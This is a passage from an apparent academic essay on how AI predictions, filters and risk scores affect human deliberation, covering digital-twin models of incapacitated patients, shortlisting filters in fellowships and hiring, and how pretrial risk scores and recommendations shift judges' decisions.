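The best-known result of this kind is an accuracy of 85%. It comes from the 2024 version of a study by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, and a language model then used the transcripts to answer questions as each person would. The participants answered the same questions themselves, and did so again two weeks later. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, 85% was not the share of survey answers that the model matched. It was a ratio:

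normalised accuracy = (model's agreement with the person) / (person's agreement with their own earlier answers)

The ratio accounts for people's inconsistency, but it can make a weak prediction look strong. In the study's current version, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, people repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time on the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes. The model matched 69.4% of their answers from the interviews alone, for a ratio of about 87%. But giving everyone the sample's most common answer would match 59.3%, for a ratio of about 75%, without any knowledge of the individual.

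The model did better when it had each person's answers to other survey questions as well as the interview:

| What Park and colleagues predicted | From demographics | From interview and survey | Same person two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social survey answers (share matched) | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Personality traits (correlation) | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Choices in economic games (average error, lower is better) | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

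On the survey, personal detail closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of a demographic guess and the consistency of the person's own answers. It did not help in the games, where participants divided or risked real money. Assigning everybody the average choice would have given an error of 0.28. The model predicted what people said about themselves much better than what they did with money at stake.

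Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. A digital twin, in their sense, is a language model supplied with rich information about one individual in order to imitate that person. They gave GPT-4.1 each participant's answers to more than 500 questions, then put the people and their twins through 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article. They scored accuracy as

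accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the twin's answer and the person's) / (range of the scale)

so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scores 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748. Models that had only 14 demographic facts averaged 0.746, which was not significantly different, and models that knew nothing about the person averaged 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629. An earlier test of the same twins had reported a normalised accuracy of 88%, but without a demographic baseline to compare it with.

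The twins were somewhat better than the demographic models at ranking people. Their answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with those of the people they imitated, against 0.15 for the demographic models. Peng and colleagues explain how ranking can improve while accuracy doesn't. If two similar people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4, a demographic model might answer 3 for both, while their twins answer 3 and 5. The twins get the order right, but each answer is still one point off. Knowing how S's wishes rank against other people's is little help in deciding whether to continue her tube feeding, because that decision depends on what S herself would want.

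Newer models probably don't explain the whole difference between the two studies, because Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and found no overall improvement. The questions also differed. Park and colleagues removed survey items that duplicated the interview, but they estimate that the interviews still contained explicit answers to about one item in ten and a basis for inferring about four in ten more. Peng's participants often faced material unlike anything in their twins' data. A treatment decision could resemble either study, since S may have talked for years about faith and dependence or may never have written anything relevant to tube feeding.

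### Centaur and the next choice

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a model with a different aim. The researchers made it by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by 60,092 participants in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from what the participant has done so far in the experiment. Its input does not identify the participant.

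Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose data they had left out of the training. They scored each model by the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and specialised psychological models 0.56, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment, but it was often wrong about the next choice.

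Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) object in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that predicting someone's next choice is easier than producing a whole series of choices. They describe a game with two options, one of which pays out more often until the odds suddenly reverse. A rule that mostly repeats the player's last choice will predict a sensible player well, failing mainly when the player switches. When the same rule plays the game itself, it tends to stay with the losing option after the reversal. When Centaur had to continue from its own choices in this game, it adapted weakly to the reversal, and in some runs not at all.

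The comparison data for that game came from a standard learning model, not people. Namazova and colleagues did use human data for another game. People explore more in that game when they have more turns left, and Centaur failed to reproduce this pattern. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration in the same game, using a different measure. The disagreement matters for patients because a model of S would have to predict one choice in a situation she had never faced, with no recent run of similar choices to continue from.

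*Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes a more basic criticism, that Centaur specifies no cognitive mechanisms and so is not a model of thinking. A surrogate might not care as long as the predictions were right, but in a new kind of case he would face the same problem as someone relying on the wolf detector.

### From prediction to respect

The argument for following a model of S can be set out in three steps:

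1. To respect a person is to follow her values.
2. The model predicts what her values imply for this decision.
3. So following the model respects her.

The digital twin studies bear only indirectly on premise 2 because they did not test treatment decisions for incapacitated patients. Nobody can check what S herself would choose. Earp and colleagues note that the closest available test is to ask competent people about hypothetical situations, and people do not always choose in reality what they choose in a questionnaire. Some patients may also have no settled preference to predict, in which case a model limited to yes or no will output a preference they do not have.

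Premise 2 also conflates what a person would choose with what her values imply. A man who values his health but has refused every screening appointment for twenty years would probably refuse the next one. A model trained on his behaviour would predict the refusal, while a model reasoning from his stated values might predict that he would go. Park's and Peng's simulations both tended to be more rational than the people they imitated, so the error could be in either direction. Substituted judgment is based on what the patient would decide, and the argument needs to show why that should count as following his values when the two differ.

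Premise 1 leaves out how the decision is made. Rid, Wesley and colleagues (2014), in *Patients' priorities for treatment decision making during periods of incapacity*, found that patients had three main goals: to receive treatment that fits their own preferences, to reduce the burden on their family, and to involve their family. No goal was the top priority for a clear majority. If S would have wanted her husband to decide, even if he might get it wrong, overruling him with a more accurate prediction would go against her values. Earp and colleagues accept that such preferences matter and want P4 use to be voluntary wherever possible.

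Some critics say that a machine cannot respect S's autonomy because it cannot appreciate her reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that we don't demand this of surrogates. If a surrogate correctly reports what S said she wanted last month, we accept the report even if he doesn't understand why she wanted it. This reply is weaker than it seems, because that surrogate is passing on something S said, while the P4 infers something she may never have said. A fairer comparison is with a surrogate who also has to guess. Earp and colleagues have a good case there, since a relative's guess has no obvious claim to more respect than a better-informed one.

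DeVita argues in *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?* that even a system that reliably predicted human judgments would lack the moral knowledge people gain by living among others. This is a stronger objection to letting a system decide what is right than to using the P4, which is meant to estimate what S would want.

The strongest objection is that the conclusion does not follow, because a predicted choice is one that nobody has made. Suppose Ruth, a competent patient, can have a slow-growing tumour removed or monitored. A model gives a 99% probability that she would agree to removal, so a surgeon operates while she is under anaesthetic for something else. He has wronged her even if she would have agreed, because a forecast of her consent does not give him the permission that her consent would have given. If he had asked her, she could also have asked questions, set conditions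 or changed her mind.

So following someone's values is not enough to respect her when she can choose for herself. Defenders of the P4 can accept this and restrict the argument to people who cannot. S cannot choose now, so a good prediction may be the best remaining way to take her seriously. An advance directive is still better evidence, and it has its own authority because it records a decision she made. If S had agreed beforehand to the use of a P4, that agreement would carry some of the same authority.

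### Predicting oneself while deciding

Ruth could also consult a model of herself before she decides. According to a thesis associated with the philosopher Isaac Levi, deliberation crowds out prediction: while a person is deciding between options, she cannot coherently assign probabilities to her choosing each of them. Part of the motivation comes from decision theory, where a standard way to calculate the value of an option *a* is

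*U*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*)

Here *o* stands for each possible outcome, *P*(*o* | *a*) is its probability if Ruth chooses *a*, and *u*(*o*) is how much she values it. The formula does not include the probability that she will choose *a*. If Ruth learns that she is 90% likely to have the operation, she learns nothing about whether it will work or how bad the recovery would be.

The thesis is probably too strong. People predict their own choices while those are still open, as when someone who is trying to drink less expects to accept a third glass and arranges to leave early. A weaker claim seems right, and it is close to Richard Moran's view of the first-person standpoint. Ruth normally answers "what will I do?" by considering what to do, whereas an observer answers it by looking at evidence about her. If Ruth only forecasts her decision, she is no longer deciding what to do.

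Predicting what a patient will choose can help her deliberate. If a model predicts that she will refuse surgery because she has always avoided hospitals, she can ask whether that is a reason to refuse or only a habit. She may then follow the prediction or defy it, and her reasoning affects her choice either way.

But showing Ruth the forecast can also change her choice. Let *p* be the forecast probability that she has surgery, and *f*(*p*) the probability that she has it after seeing the forecast. The forecast is accurate if *f*(*p*) = *p*. If Ruth is undecided and tends to trust the model, this might hold at both *p* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.1. Either forecast would then prove accurate over many patients like her, and whoever chose which one to show would largely have chosen the treatment. A model's accuracy therefore cannot show that its users decided for themselves.

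### Where the model displaces deliberation

The model does not displace S's own deliberation, because she cannot deliberate. It may displace her family's. Under substituted judgment, much of what her husband and parents do is itself prediction, and Rid and Wendler report that many surrogates find it easier when they can see themselves as carrying out the patient's wishes. But a probability still has to lead to a decision. If wrongly ending treatment is *b* times as bad as wrongly continuing it, one should end it only when the probability that S would refuse is above

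*b* / (1 + *b*)

If *b* is 4, the threshold is 80%. A 70% probability that S would refuse would then favour continuing, even though she would probably refuse. Somebody has to judge how bad each mistake would be. One could try to predict how S would have weighed the two mistakes, but that prediction would also be uncertain.

If the hospital gives her family the prediction as one piece of evidence, they can make that judgment and can also object that the model relies on posts she wrote at nineteen. Rid and Wendler suggest testing this arrangement against others in which the prediction serves as a weak or a strong default. If the default is strong enough, the family might sign a decision that their own reasoning could no longer change.

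Whether Ruth still deliberates when she consults her model depends on how she uses its answer. She might weigh the options herself, then read the answer and reconsider a point she had missed. She might also read the answer first and stop there, in which case she chooses in name only, even though she signs the same consent form.

If the hospital uses the model instead of asking Ruth, it completely displaces her deliberation, however accurate the model is. In the terms of the last section, the model both simulates her judgment and replaces it. She might have authorised this, as people let an assistant book their appointments, and then she would at least have deliberated about whether to delegate. But the case for predicting S's choice depends on there being no one to ask, whereas Ruth is in the waiting room and the hospital could ask her about the operation.

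## Filtering the options before a person sees them

Ruth's hospital at least knew whom to ask. When a filter removes an applicant's file, the fellowship panel may never learn that she applied.

### Why a panel can't override a filter

Suppose a system ranks an applicant called Amina 60th out of 100. The panel can still open her file and award her the fellowship, and anyone who compared the ranking with the award could see the override. Now suppose the system passes on only five files, and hers is not among them. The panel has no recommendation about Amina to override, so an auditor who counted overrides would find none and might wrongly conclude that the panel had agreed to reject her.

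In practice, scores and filters overlap. A ranking works as a filter if nobody reads below tenth place, and a filter works more like a score if the panel gets a list of the removed names and can call up any file. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied hiring software that labelled applicants "recommend" or "do not recommend". They treat "do not recommend" as a rejection because each position drew 2,404 applications on average and nobody could read them all. They also cite earlier research on smaller pools, where applicants in the bottom half of a ranking still reached the shortlist 18 to 31% of the time. The same software could therefore serve as advice at a small firm but as a filter at a large one.

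### Agendas and consideration sets

Voting theorists study a similar power under the name of agenda-setting, which is the power to decide what a committee votes on. Suppose three panellists rank three finalists as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Panellist 1** | Amina | Ben | Chloe |
| **Panellist 2** | Ben | Chloe | Amina |
| **Panellist 3** | Chloe | Amina | Ben |

In votes between two finalists, Amina beats Ben, Ben beats Chloe, and Chloe beats Amina, each time by two to one. Chloe wins if a filter removes Ben, Amina wins if it removes Chloe, and Ben wins if it removes Amina. Whoever controls the filter can pick the winner without changing anyone's opinion.

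Preferences don't always form a cycle like this. If one applicant would beat every other in a two-way vote, the filter can change the result only by removing her. But the panel may not know whom the filter removed, whereas committee members usually know what the chair has kept off the agenda and can protest.

Researchers who study consumers describe choice in a similar way. They call the options a buyer actually weighs, perhaps three of the thirty phones in a shop, the consideration set. The probability of choosing option *a* is then

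*P*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*C*) × *P*(*a* | *C*)

where the sum covers every possible consideration set *C* that contains *a*. *P*(*C*) is the probability that the buyer considers exactly that set, and *P*(*a* | *C*) is the probability of picking *a* from it. When a system filters the applications, it determines *C*, and the panel's deliberation affects only *P*(*a* | *C*).

### What a filter costs and what it saves

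In a hypothetical example, a filter passes 5 of 100 applicants to a panel. There is a 60% chance that these 5 include the applicant the panel would have ranked first if it had studied all 100 files properly. The panel can therefore pick that applicant at most 60% of the time, however well it deliberates.

*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) contains a formal version of this limit. It simulates an expert who identifies species from photographs and always recognises the right answer if it is listed, so the expert is right exactly as often as the list includes it. The limit can differ between species. Likewise, a fellowship filter that keeps 60% of first choices overall might keep nearly all of those from famous universities and few of the others.

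The case for the filter is that it saves time. Suppose the panel has 300 minutes, which is 3 minutes for each of 100 files or 60 minutes for each of 5. If it finds its first choice 30% of the time among 100 files, and 90% of the time on a shortlist that contains her, its chance of success with the filter is

0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54

so the filter raises the chance from 0.30 to 0.54. With these reading times, it would help as long as the first choice survived more than a third of the time (0.30 / 0.90). Picking five files at random would keep her only 5% of the time and would be much worse than no filter.

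Michael Kurtz, an astronomer writing about information retrieval, recognised both effects in *Advice from the Oracle* (Kurtz, 2018), an essay that seems to date from the early 1990s. He observes that we lose some control when a machine decides which information reaches the person deciding. He thinks such a system is worthwhile only if it strengthens the decisions people still make, for instance by freeing their time, more than it takes decisions away from them. The invented filter does well by that standard, but it changes how the panel fails. Without the filter, the panel misses its first choice in 70 cases out of 100, always with her file in front of it. With the filter, it misses her in 46, but in 40 of those it never had her file, so it has less chance of discovering the mistake.

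### Experiments with narrowed choices

*Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a filter that gives a person a short list of possible answers, called a prediction set, and requires them to choose from it. People using it don't have to judge when to trust the system, a skill that earlier research had found difficult to teach.

The method uses a classifier, a program that scores every possible label for an image between 0 and 1. Researchers run it on images whose correct labels they know. For each image they calculate 1 minus the score of the correct label, which is large when the classifier did badly. Suppose they have 120 images and want to keep the right answer 90% of the time. They sort the 120 results from smallest to largest and take the 109th as the cut-off (0.9 × 121, rounded up). For a new image, the prediction set contains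 every label for which 1 minus the score is no larger than the cut-off. It will include the correct label about 90% of the time, provided the new images resemble the old ones. The sets vary in length, so a confusing image can produce a longer list, which isn't possible under a rule that always keeps five applicants.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested the method on 2,751 online participants, who identified objects such as ovens, boats and bears in distorted photographs. People were right 76% of the time without help, and the classifier was right 85% of the time. Across the whole range of competitive filter settings, participants who had to choose from the prediction set were more accurate than those who could also select "Other" and give a different answer.

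This result challenges the view that people should always be able to reject the list. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain it by noting that people who had the "Other" option found a correct answer outside the set less often than they gave a wrong answer when the set contained the right one. But some of those wrong answers were presumably also in the set, and removing the "Other" option would not have prevented them. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much leaving the set hurt accuracy, although the difference in overall accuracy stands.

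Average accuracy also hides what Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call counterfactual harm, which occurs when a person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. They estimated it by counting the cases in which people had given the right answer unaided and the filter would have removed that answer. This assumes that anyone who can find the right answer on a long list can also find it on a shorter list that still contains it. No experiment can verify this plausible assumption, because nobody can see the same question for the first time both with and without the filter. In their data, every filter that restricted people's choices did some harm, and the most accurate filters exceeded a harm limit of 1%.

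We can estimate the same loss for the fellowship. If the filter's mistakes are unrelated to the panel's, in 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% of competitions the filter removes a first choice whom the panel would have found unaided. In another 36%, the panel finds its first choice only because of the filter. The difference is the gain of 24 percentage points calculated above, but that gain does not help an applicant who would have won without the filter.

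*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extends filtering from single answers to a series of connected choices. In the study, 1,600 people played a game in which a fire spreads across a grid of 100 tiles and the player repeatedly chooses one burning tile to put out. An AI trained on the game rated each burning tile, and the filter kept those rated within a distance ε of the best, after adding a little randomness. Players could choose any burning tile when ε was 1, but only the one the AI rated highest when ε was near 0. They did best with ε around 0.1, performing about 30% better than unaided players and 2.3% better than the AI playing alone.

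The 2.3% matters more here than the 30%, because letting the AI play would have produced most of the improvement over unaided players. People's choices among the remaining tiles seem to have mattered, since they did better than always taking the AI's top choice. But the margin is small, and the researchers identified the best setting from the results, which probably makes that setting look slightly better than it is. A comparison with random choices from the same tiles would help show how much people's reasoning added.

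Both experiments used tasks with a correct answer or a score. A fellowship panel has neither, so its filter would probably have to learn from past awards. At best, it would reliably keep the kind of applicant that earlier panels liked. The panel would also have to decide how to read the list, and *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to use a prediction set is underdefined. If a panel receives five names without scores, it can't tell whether the system found five equally strong applicants or one strong applicant and four doubtful ones.

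### Filters in hiring

Employers have the panel's problem on a much larger scale. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, studied a junior software job that attracted 34,493 applications. They randomly divided the applicants into two groups. In one group, recruiters used CVs and an automated CV score to shortlist people. Applicants in the other group were first invited to a 30-to-40-minute interview with an AI, and recruiters also saw a report on those who completed it. Hiring managers then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which group they came from.

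Candidates from the AI-interview group passed 20 percentage points more often. The standard error was 11.8 points, so this could be chance, but a companion experiment found a gain of 17.5 points with a standard error of 8.5. In that experiment every candidate had completed the AI interview and only some recruiters saw the reports, so the benefit came from better information and not from a smaller pool. (Two of the four authors are affiliated with the company that runs the platform.)

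About three quarters of the invited applicants didn't complete the interview. Recruiters had reason to concentrate on those who did, although no algorithm rejected the rest. CV quality, education, experience and gender together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. Aka and colleagues think completing the interview mainly reflected how much someone wanted a new job. If so, the requirement may have removed good applicants who were less eager for one.

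The pass rate measures the shortlist's precision, whereas the 60% limit in the fellowship example concerns recall. A filter can improve precision while rejecting the best applicant, and hiring records won't show this because nobody interviews the people it rejects. An employer could check by sending a random few of them to interview without telling the interviewers.

Language models that screen CVs present the same difficulty. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, say that researchers have shown that some models are biased between demographic groups, but that few studies measure whether the models make valid selections. One reason is that researchers lack a large collection of CVs with a known correct ranking. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) uses a more modest test on four models. It assumes that a CV with every required qualification should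 reach the shortlist, then removes one of those qualifications or adds a preferred skill to see how the models respond. This can show whether a filter follows the job description, but not whether it removes someone who would have persuaded the employer to look beyond the description.

### People have always filtered

One reply to these worries is that people have always filtered by habit, reputation or deadline. This is true, and it makes the earlier calculation unfair to the panel, which would not give every file three minutes if it had no software. It might skim each file for one minute and then spend 40 minutes on each of the best five, which also takes 300 minutes. If the skim kept the panel's first choice 70% of the time, and the panel then recognised her 85% of the time, its chance of success would be about 0.60, compared with 0.54 with the software. These numbers are also invented,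 but they illustrate why the software should be compared with the panel's own filter.

Some traditional filters are also more acceptable than their results suggest. A deadline excludes people regardless of merit, but applicants know about it in advance, and the panel can waive it for someone whose house flooded. Filtering by reputation is harder to defend. A panellist who sets aside every file from a college he hasn't heard of may do as much damage as a bad algorithm, and he may not notice he is doing it. But colleagues with access to those files can still ask him why he rejected one.

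Automated filters have an advantage over human recruiters because researchers can rerun them. Bommasani and colleagues had a hiring vendor, pymetrics, test a random sample of applicants against 495 of its models, including models for jobs those people had never applied for. At least 52 models recommended each applicant for whom the researchers obtained results. Nobody could ask hundreds of recruiters to reassess applicants in this way. Whether a machine does the filtering therefore matters less than whether someone can examine what it removed and whether another institution is likely to make the same mistake.

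### One filter for many institutions

Suppose Amina would be the first choice of four foundations, and each uses its own filter, which keeps her with probability 0.6. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least one panel sees her file is

1 − 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.97

If all four panels use the same filter and it gives the same result each time, the probability that at least one panel considers her is still 0.6. In the other 40% of cases, all four panels deliberate carefully without knowing about her.

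Bommasani and colleagues looked for this effect in 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and planning, and pymetrics compared their play with that of people already in the job. It reused each applicant's results for 330 days, so a poor result could count against them with several employers for most of a year. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If the four decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have been rejected from all four. The researchers' own baseline, which uses the rejection rate for each position, also underestimated how many people were rejected everywhere, whatever the number of applications.

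They contrast this with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, where rejections did follow the pattern of independent decisions. The comparison is limited because the earlier researchers designed their applicants to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ways that many employers care about. Some would do badly everywhere even if all 156 employers had separate filters. The excess rejections are real, but the study doesn't show how many result from employers sharing a vendor. It also didn't test whether the games predict job performance.

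Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the usual objection to shared algorithms is mistaken. If four foundations have four fellowships, four people will receive them whether or not the foundations share an algorithm, so sharing one changes who misses out but not how many people do. They also doubt that an applicant who doesn't get the job benefits much from having a person read her file.

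This is a good answer to the claim that a shared filter must leave more people with nothing. The concern about deliberation remains, because a second panel's reading gives somebody a chance to notice what the other filter missed, which is valuable even if Amina loses. Hedden and Raghavan accept a related argument about information. In their model, two firms hire one person each, and each firm does better by using a shared, more accurate algorithm, whatever the other does. Yet the two hires can be better on average if both firms use their own, less accurate methods, because independent methods bring more information to the decision. One could combine many algorithms into a better one, but they consider it unclear whether this is practical.

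They also suggest that a shared algorithm could make discrimination easier to detect, since there is only one ranking to examine, but that depends on who is allowed to examine it and how. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. US guidelines call for scrutiny when the ratio between such rates falls below 0.8, and here it was 0.90. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, they found a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants in 10.6% of positions. They could do this only because the vendor had given them its data, under an agreement not to disclose proprietary information.

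Most people affected by a filter have no such access. Hedden and Raghavan recount Cathy O'Neil's story of Kyle Behm, whose job applications kept failing. He learned that every firm he had applied to used the same algorithm, which seemed to mark him down for a mental health condition. An employer looking at its own shortlist would have had no reason to ask about him.

A fellowship panel that can't read 100 files can still deliberate about its filter by arguing about the criteria before the competition opens and reading a few of the removed files afterwards. It can't do either if the filter's vendor keeps both the criteria and the removed files secret.

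## Scores and recommendations

Unlike a filter, a score leaves every option open, so it can influence a decision only by changing what the decision-maker believes, what she focuses on or what she expects to happen to her afterwards.

### How a score could change a release decision

Suppose police have arrested a man called Leo for theft, and a judge must decide whether to release him until his trial. If she detains him, he will lose his job and his children will have to stay with relatives. If she releases him, he may miss his court date or commit another offence. She rates the hardship of detention at 0.8 and the risk of release at 0.6, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and compares them like this:

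value of release = (weight on hardship × hardship) − (weight on risk × risk)

With equal weights of 0.5, the value is 0.40 − 0.30 = +0.10, and she releases him. Real judges don't calculate like this, but the formula helps separate the ways a score could change her decision.

Suppose the court first shows her a risk score of 0.6, the same as her own estimate. Reading it makes her think more about risk and less about Leo's children, so her weights move to 0.4 for hardship and 0.6 for risk. The value falls to 0.32 − 0.36 = −0.04, and she detains him, though the score was accurate and no fact about Leo changed. The same shift would not change her decision in a clearer case, but here she detains him once the weight on risk exceeds about 0.57 (0.8 / 1.4).

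A score can also change the judge's estimate of the risk. Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number one has just seen. If the displayed score is 0.9, she might raise her own estimate from 0.6 to 0.85. Some adjustment is reasonable because a good score is evidence, but she makes a mistake if she moves further than the score's reliability justifies.

Automation bias could also keep her from checking the score. Suppose the score is 0.9 because Leo missed two court dates, and his file contains a hospital letter that explains both. The judge would go back to 0.6 if she read the letter, but if she trusts the score, she may never open the file. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, call this an error of commission, because the person acts on a wrong recommendation. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system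 didn't flag it. The judge would make this error if a low score led her to overlook a threat in the police report.

Finally, the judge may disagree with a recommendation and follow it anyway. If she releases Leo against advice and he commits a robbery, the newspapers will report that she ignored a warning. If she counts that prospect as 0.15 against releasing him, she detains Leo even though she thinks he should go home.

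| What the score changes | Calculation | Value of release |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0.5 × 0.8) − (0.5 × 0.6) | +0.10 |
| Her weights | (0.4 × 0.8) − (0.6 × 0.6) | −0.04 |
| Her estimate of the risk (anchoring) | (0.5 × 0.8) − (0.5 × 0.85) | −0.025 |
| Which evidence she uses (automation bias) | (0.5 × 0.8) − (0.5 × 0.9) | −0.05 |
| The blame she expects | (0.5 × 0.8) − (0.5 × 0.6) − 0.15 | −0.05 |

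Leo goes to jail in the last four rows, so we can't tell from the detention order alone what happened. That matters because the remedies differ. A more accurate score would reduce the harm from anchoring and automation bias, but it would not restore the judge's original weights.

Sentencing guidelines turn facts about a case into a recommended sentence, and people sometimes get the calculation wrong. These mistakes provide some evidence that wrong numbers influence judges. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) cites a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, who used such mistakes to show that recommendations that were too high or too low changed the sentences judges gave. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that judges in Maryland tended to discount recommendations that were too high but were more likely to accept ones that were too low for violent offences, so the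 judges were not simply copying the number.

### Testing for a shift in weights

It is harder to show that a score changes the weight people give to each consideration. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a better-off one. They may have given risk more weight, or they may only have changed their estimates of each defendant's risk.

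To separate these explanations, Green and Chen recruited 2,140 people in the United States through an online marketplace. They asked 1,040 about releasing defendants before trial and 1,100 about government loans for home improvements. In each setting, half the participants saw a computer's estimate of the risk, rounded to the nearest 10%, without a recommendation. Three quarters of the participants made decisions about 30 people each, and the rest estimated the risk for 40 people each.

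Green and Chen did not ask anyone to do both tasks, because estimating a risk would have made people think about risk whether or not they saw the score. They instead assumed that the people making decisions perceived the same risk, on average, as the people making estimates from the same information. They then fitted this equation:

log-odds of detention = *a* + *b* × risk + *c* × shown + *d* × (risk × shown)

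Here "risk" is the perceived risk, and "shown" is 1 for participants who saw the score and 0 for the others. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of detention to the probability of release. If the score changed only people's estimates of risk, *c* and *d* would both be zero, because people who perceived the same risk would decide the same way whether or not they saw the score.

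In the pretrial setting, showing the score made detention decisions more sensitive to perceived risk. Each extra 10 percentage points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. Showing the score raised the chance of detention by 8.7 percentage points for a defendant with a perceived risk of 60% and lowered it by 6.3 points for one with a perceived risk of 30%.

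Leo's judge moved weight from hardship to risk, which makes release less attractive for every defendant. Green and Chen's participants instead became harsher only above a perceived risk of about 42%, where the fitted curves with and without the score cross. Below that they became more lenient, and overall detention fell from 44.5% to 42.1%. The score therefore made people's decisions depend more on risk without making them harsher in general. Green and Chen estimate that this change by itself widened the gap between detention rates for Black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points, even though it reduced detention for both groups.

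The loan results are closer to Leo's case. The score lowered participants' average estimate of default risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, but it did not significantly change the share of applicants they rejected (22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it). At a perceived risk of 30%, the score raised the estimated chance of rejection from 8.7% to 18.8%. In Green and Chen's simulations, rejections would have fallen to 14.9% if the score had changed only people's estimates, but they rose to 23.2% because people had also become more averse to risk.

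The weakest part of the design is the assumption about perceived risk. Participants who made estimates could earn a bonus for accuracy, so they may have followed the score more closely than those who made decisions. If those deciding on loans still had a 35% risk in mind, the analysis would overstate their aversion to risk. They didn't ignore the score altogether, because the applicants whose perceived risk fell most also tended to do better in the decisions. But some of the apparent change in weights could come from a difference in perceived risk between the two groups, and the pretrial result depends on the same assumption.

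Participants who had seen the score gave risk more weight in their decisions than those who hadn't, but expressed less support for doing so. They did not seem to notice any change. People can defend giving risk more weight, and may be right to do so, but they can't deliberate about a change they don't know they have made.

### Recommendations and blame in Kentucky

Green and Chen's participants spent about 19 minutes making decisions about strangers and, unlike judges, had no public reputation to protect. A change in Kentucky law allowed Albright to study how judges respond when a recommendation accompanies a risk score.

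In early 2011, court officers in Kentucky phoned judges to describe newly arrested people and could mention whether each person's risk level was low, moderate or high. From June 2011, the law recommended release without money bail for everyone at a low or moderate level. The method for calculating the levels did not change, so a judge who already knew a defendant was at moderate risk learned nothing more about the defendant from the recommendation.

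Albright examined about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013, using high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation, as the comparison group. Release without money bail rose by about 50% among low- and moderate-risk defendants. The recommendation accounts for only part of this increase, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright finds that the recommendation increased release without money bail by 30 to 40% for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

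Fear of blame could explain the effect. In a simplified form of Albright's model, a judge demands money bail when

(chance of detention × cost of detention) < (chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct)

The left side is the judge's expected loss from demanding money bail, and the right side is her expected loss from releasing the defendant. Suppose a defendant who has to pay bail has a 50% chance of staying in jail, and the judge counts that as a loss of 3, so the left side is 1.5. If a released defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct and she counts the blame as a loss of 10, the right side is 2, and she demands bail. If the recommendation halves the blame, because she can say she followed the law, the right side falls to 1 and she releases him. The same motive that made Leo's judge harsher makes this judge more lenient, because this recommendation favors release.

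Albright infers the role of blame from how well the model fits and did not observe what judges were afraid of. Some judges may instead have deferred to the legislature, which made the recommendation, because they thought elected representatives were entitled to decide how much risk the public should bear. Such deference could be well reasoned.

Elections provide more direct evidence. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct before trial changed little. Neither respect for the legislature nor new information about defendants would easily explain that timing.

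The Kentucky recommendation also contained a judgment about how much risk to accept. The state scored defendants from 0 to 24 and recommended release without money bail for everyone below 14. This covered 90% of cases, although judges had previously granted such release in only 32%. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched existing practice. The predictions were compatible with either cut-off, so the choice of 14 reflected a view about money bail. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk", but legislators had already weighed some of the considerations without knowing anything about the defendant.

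### What happened in randomised trials

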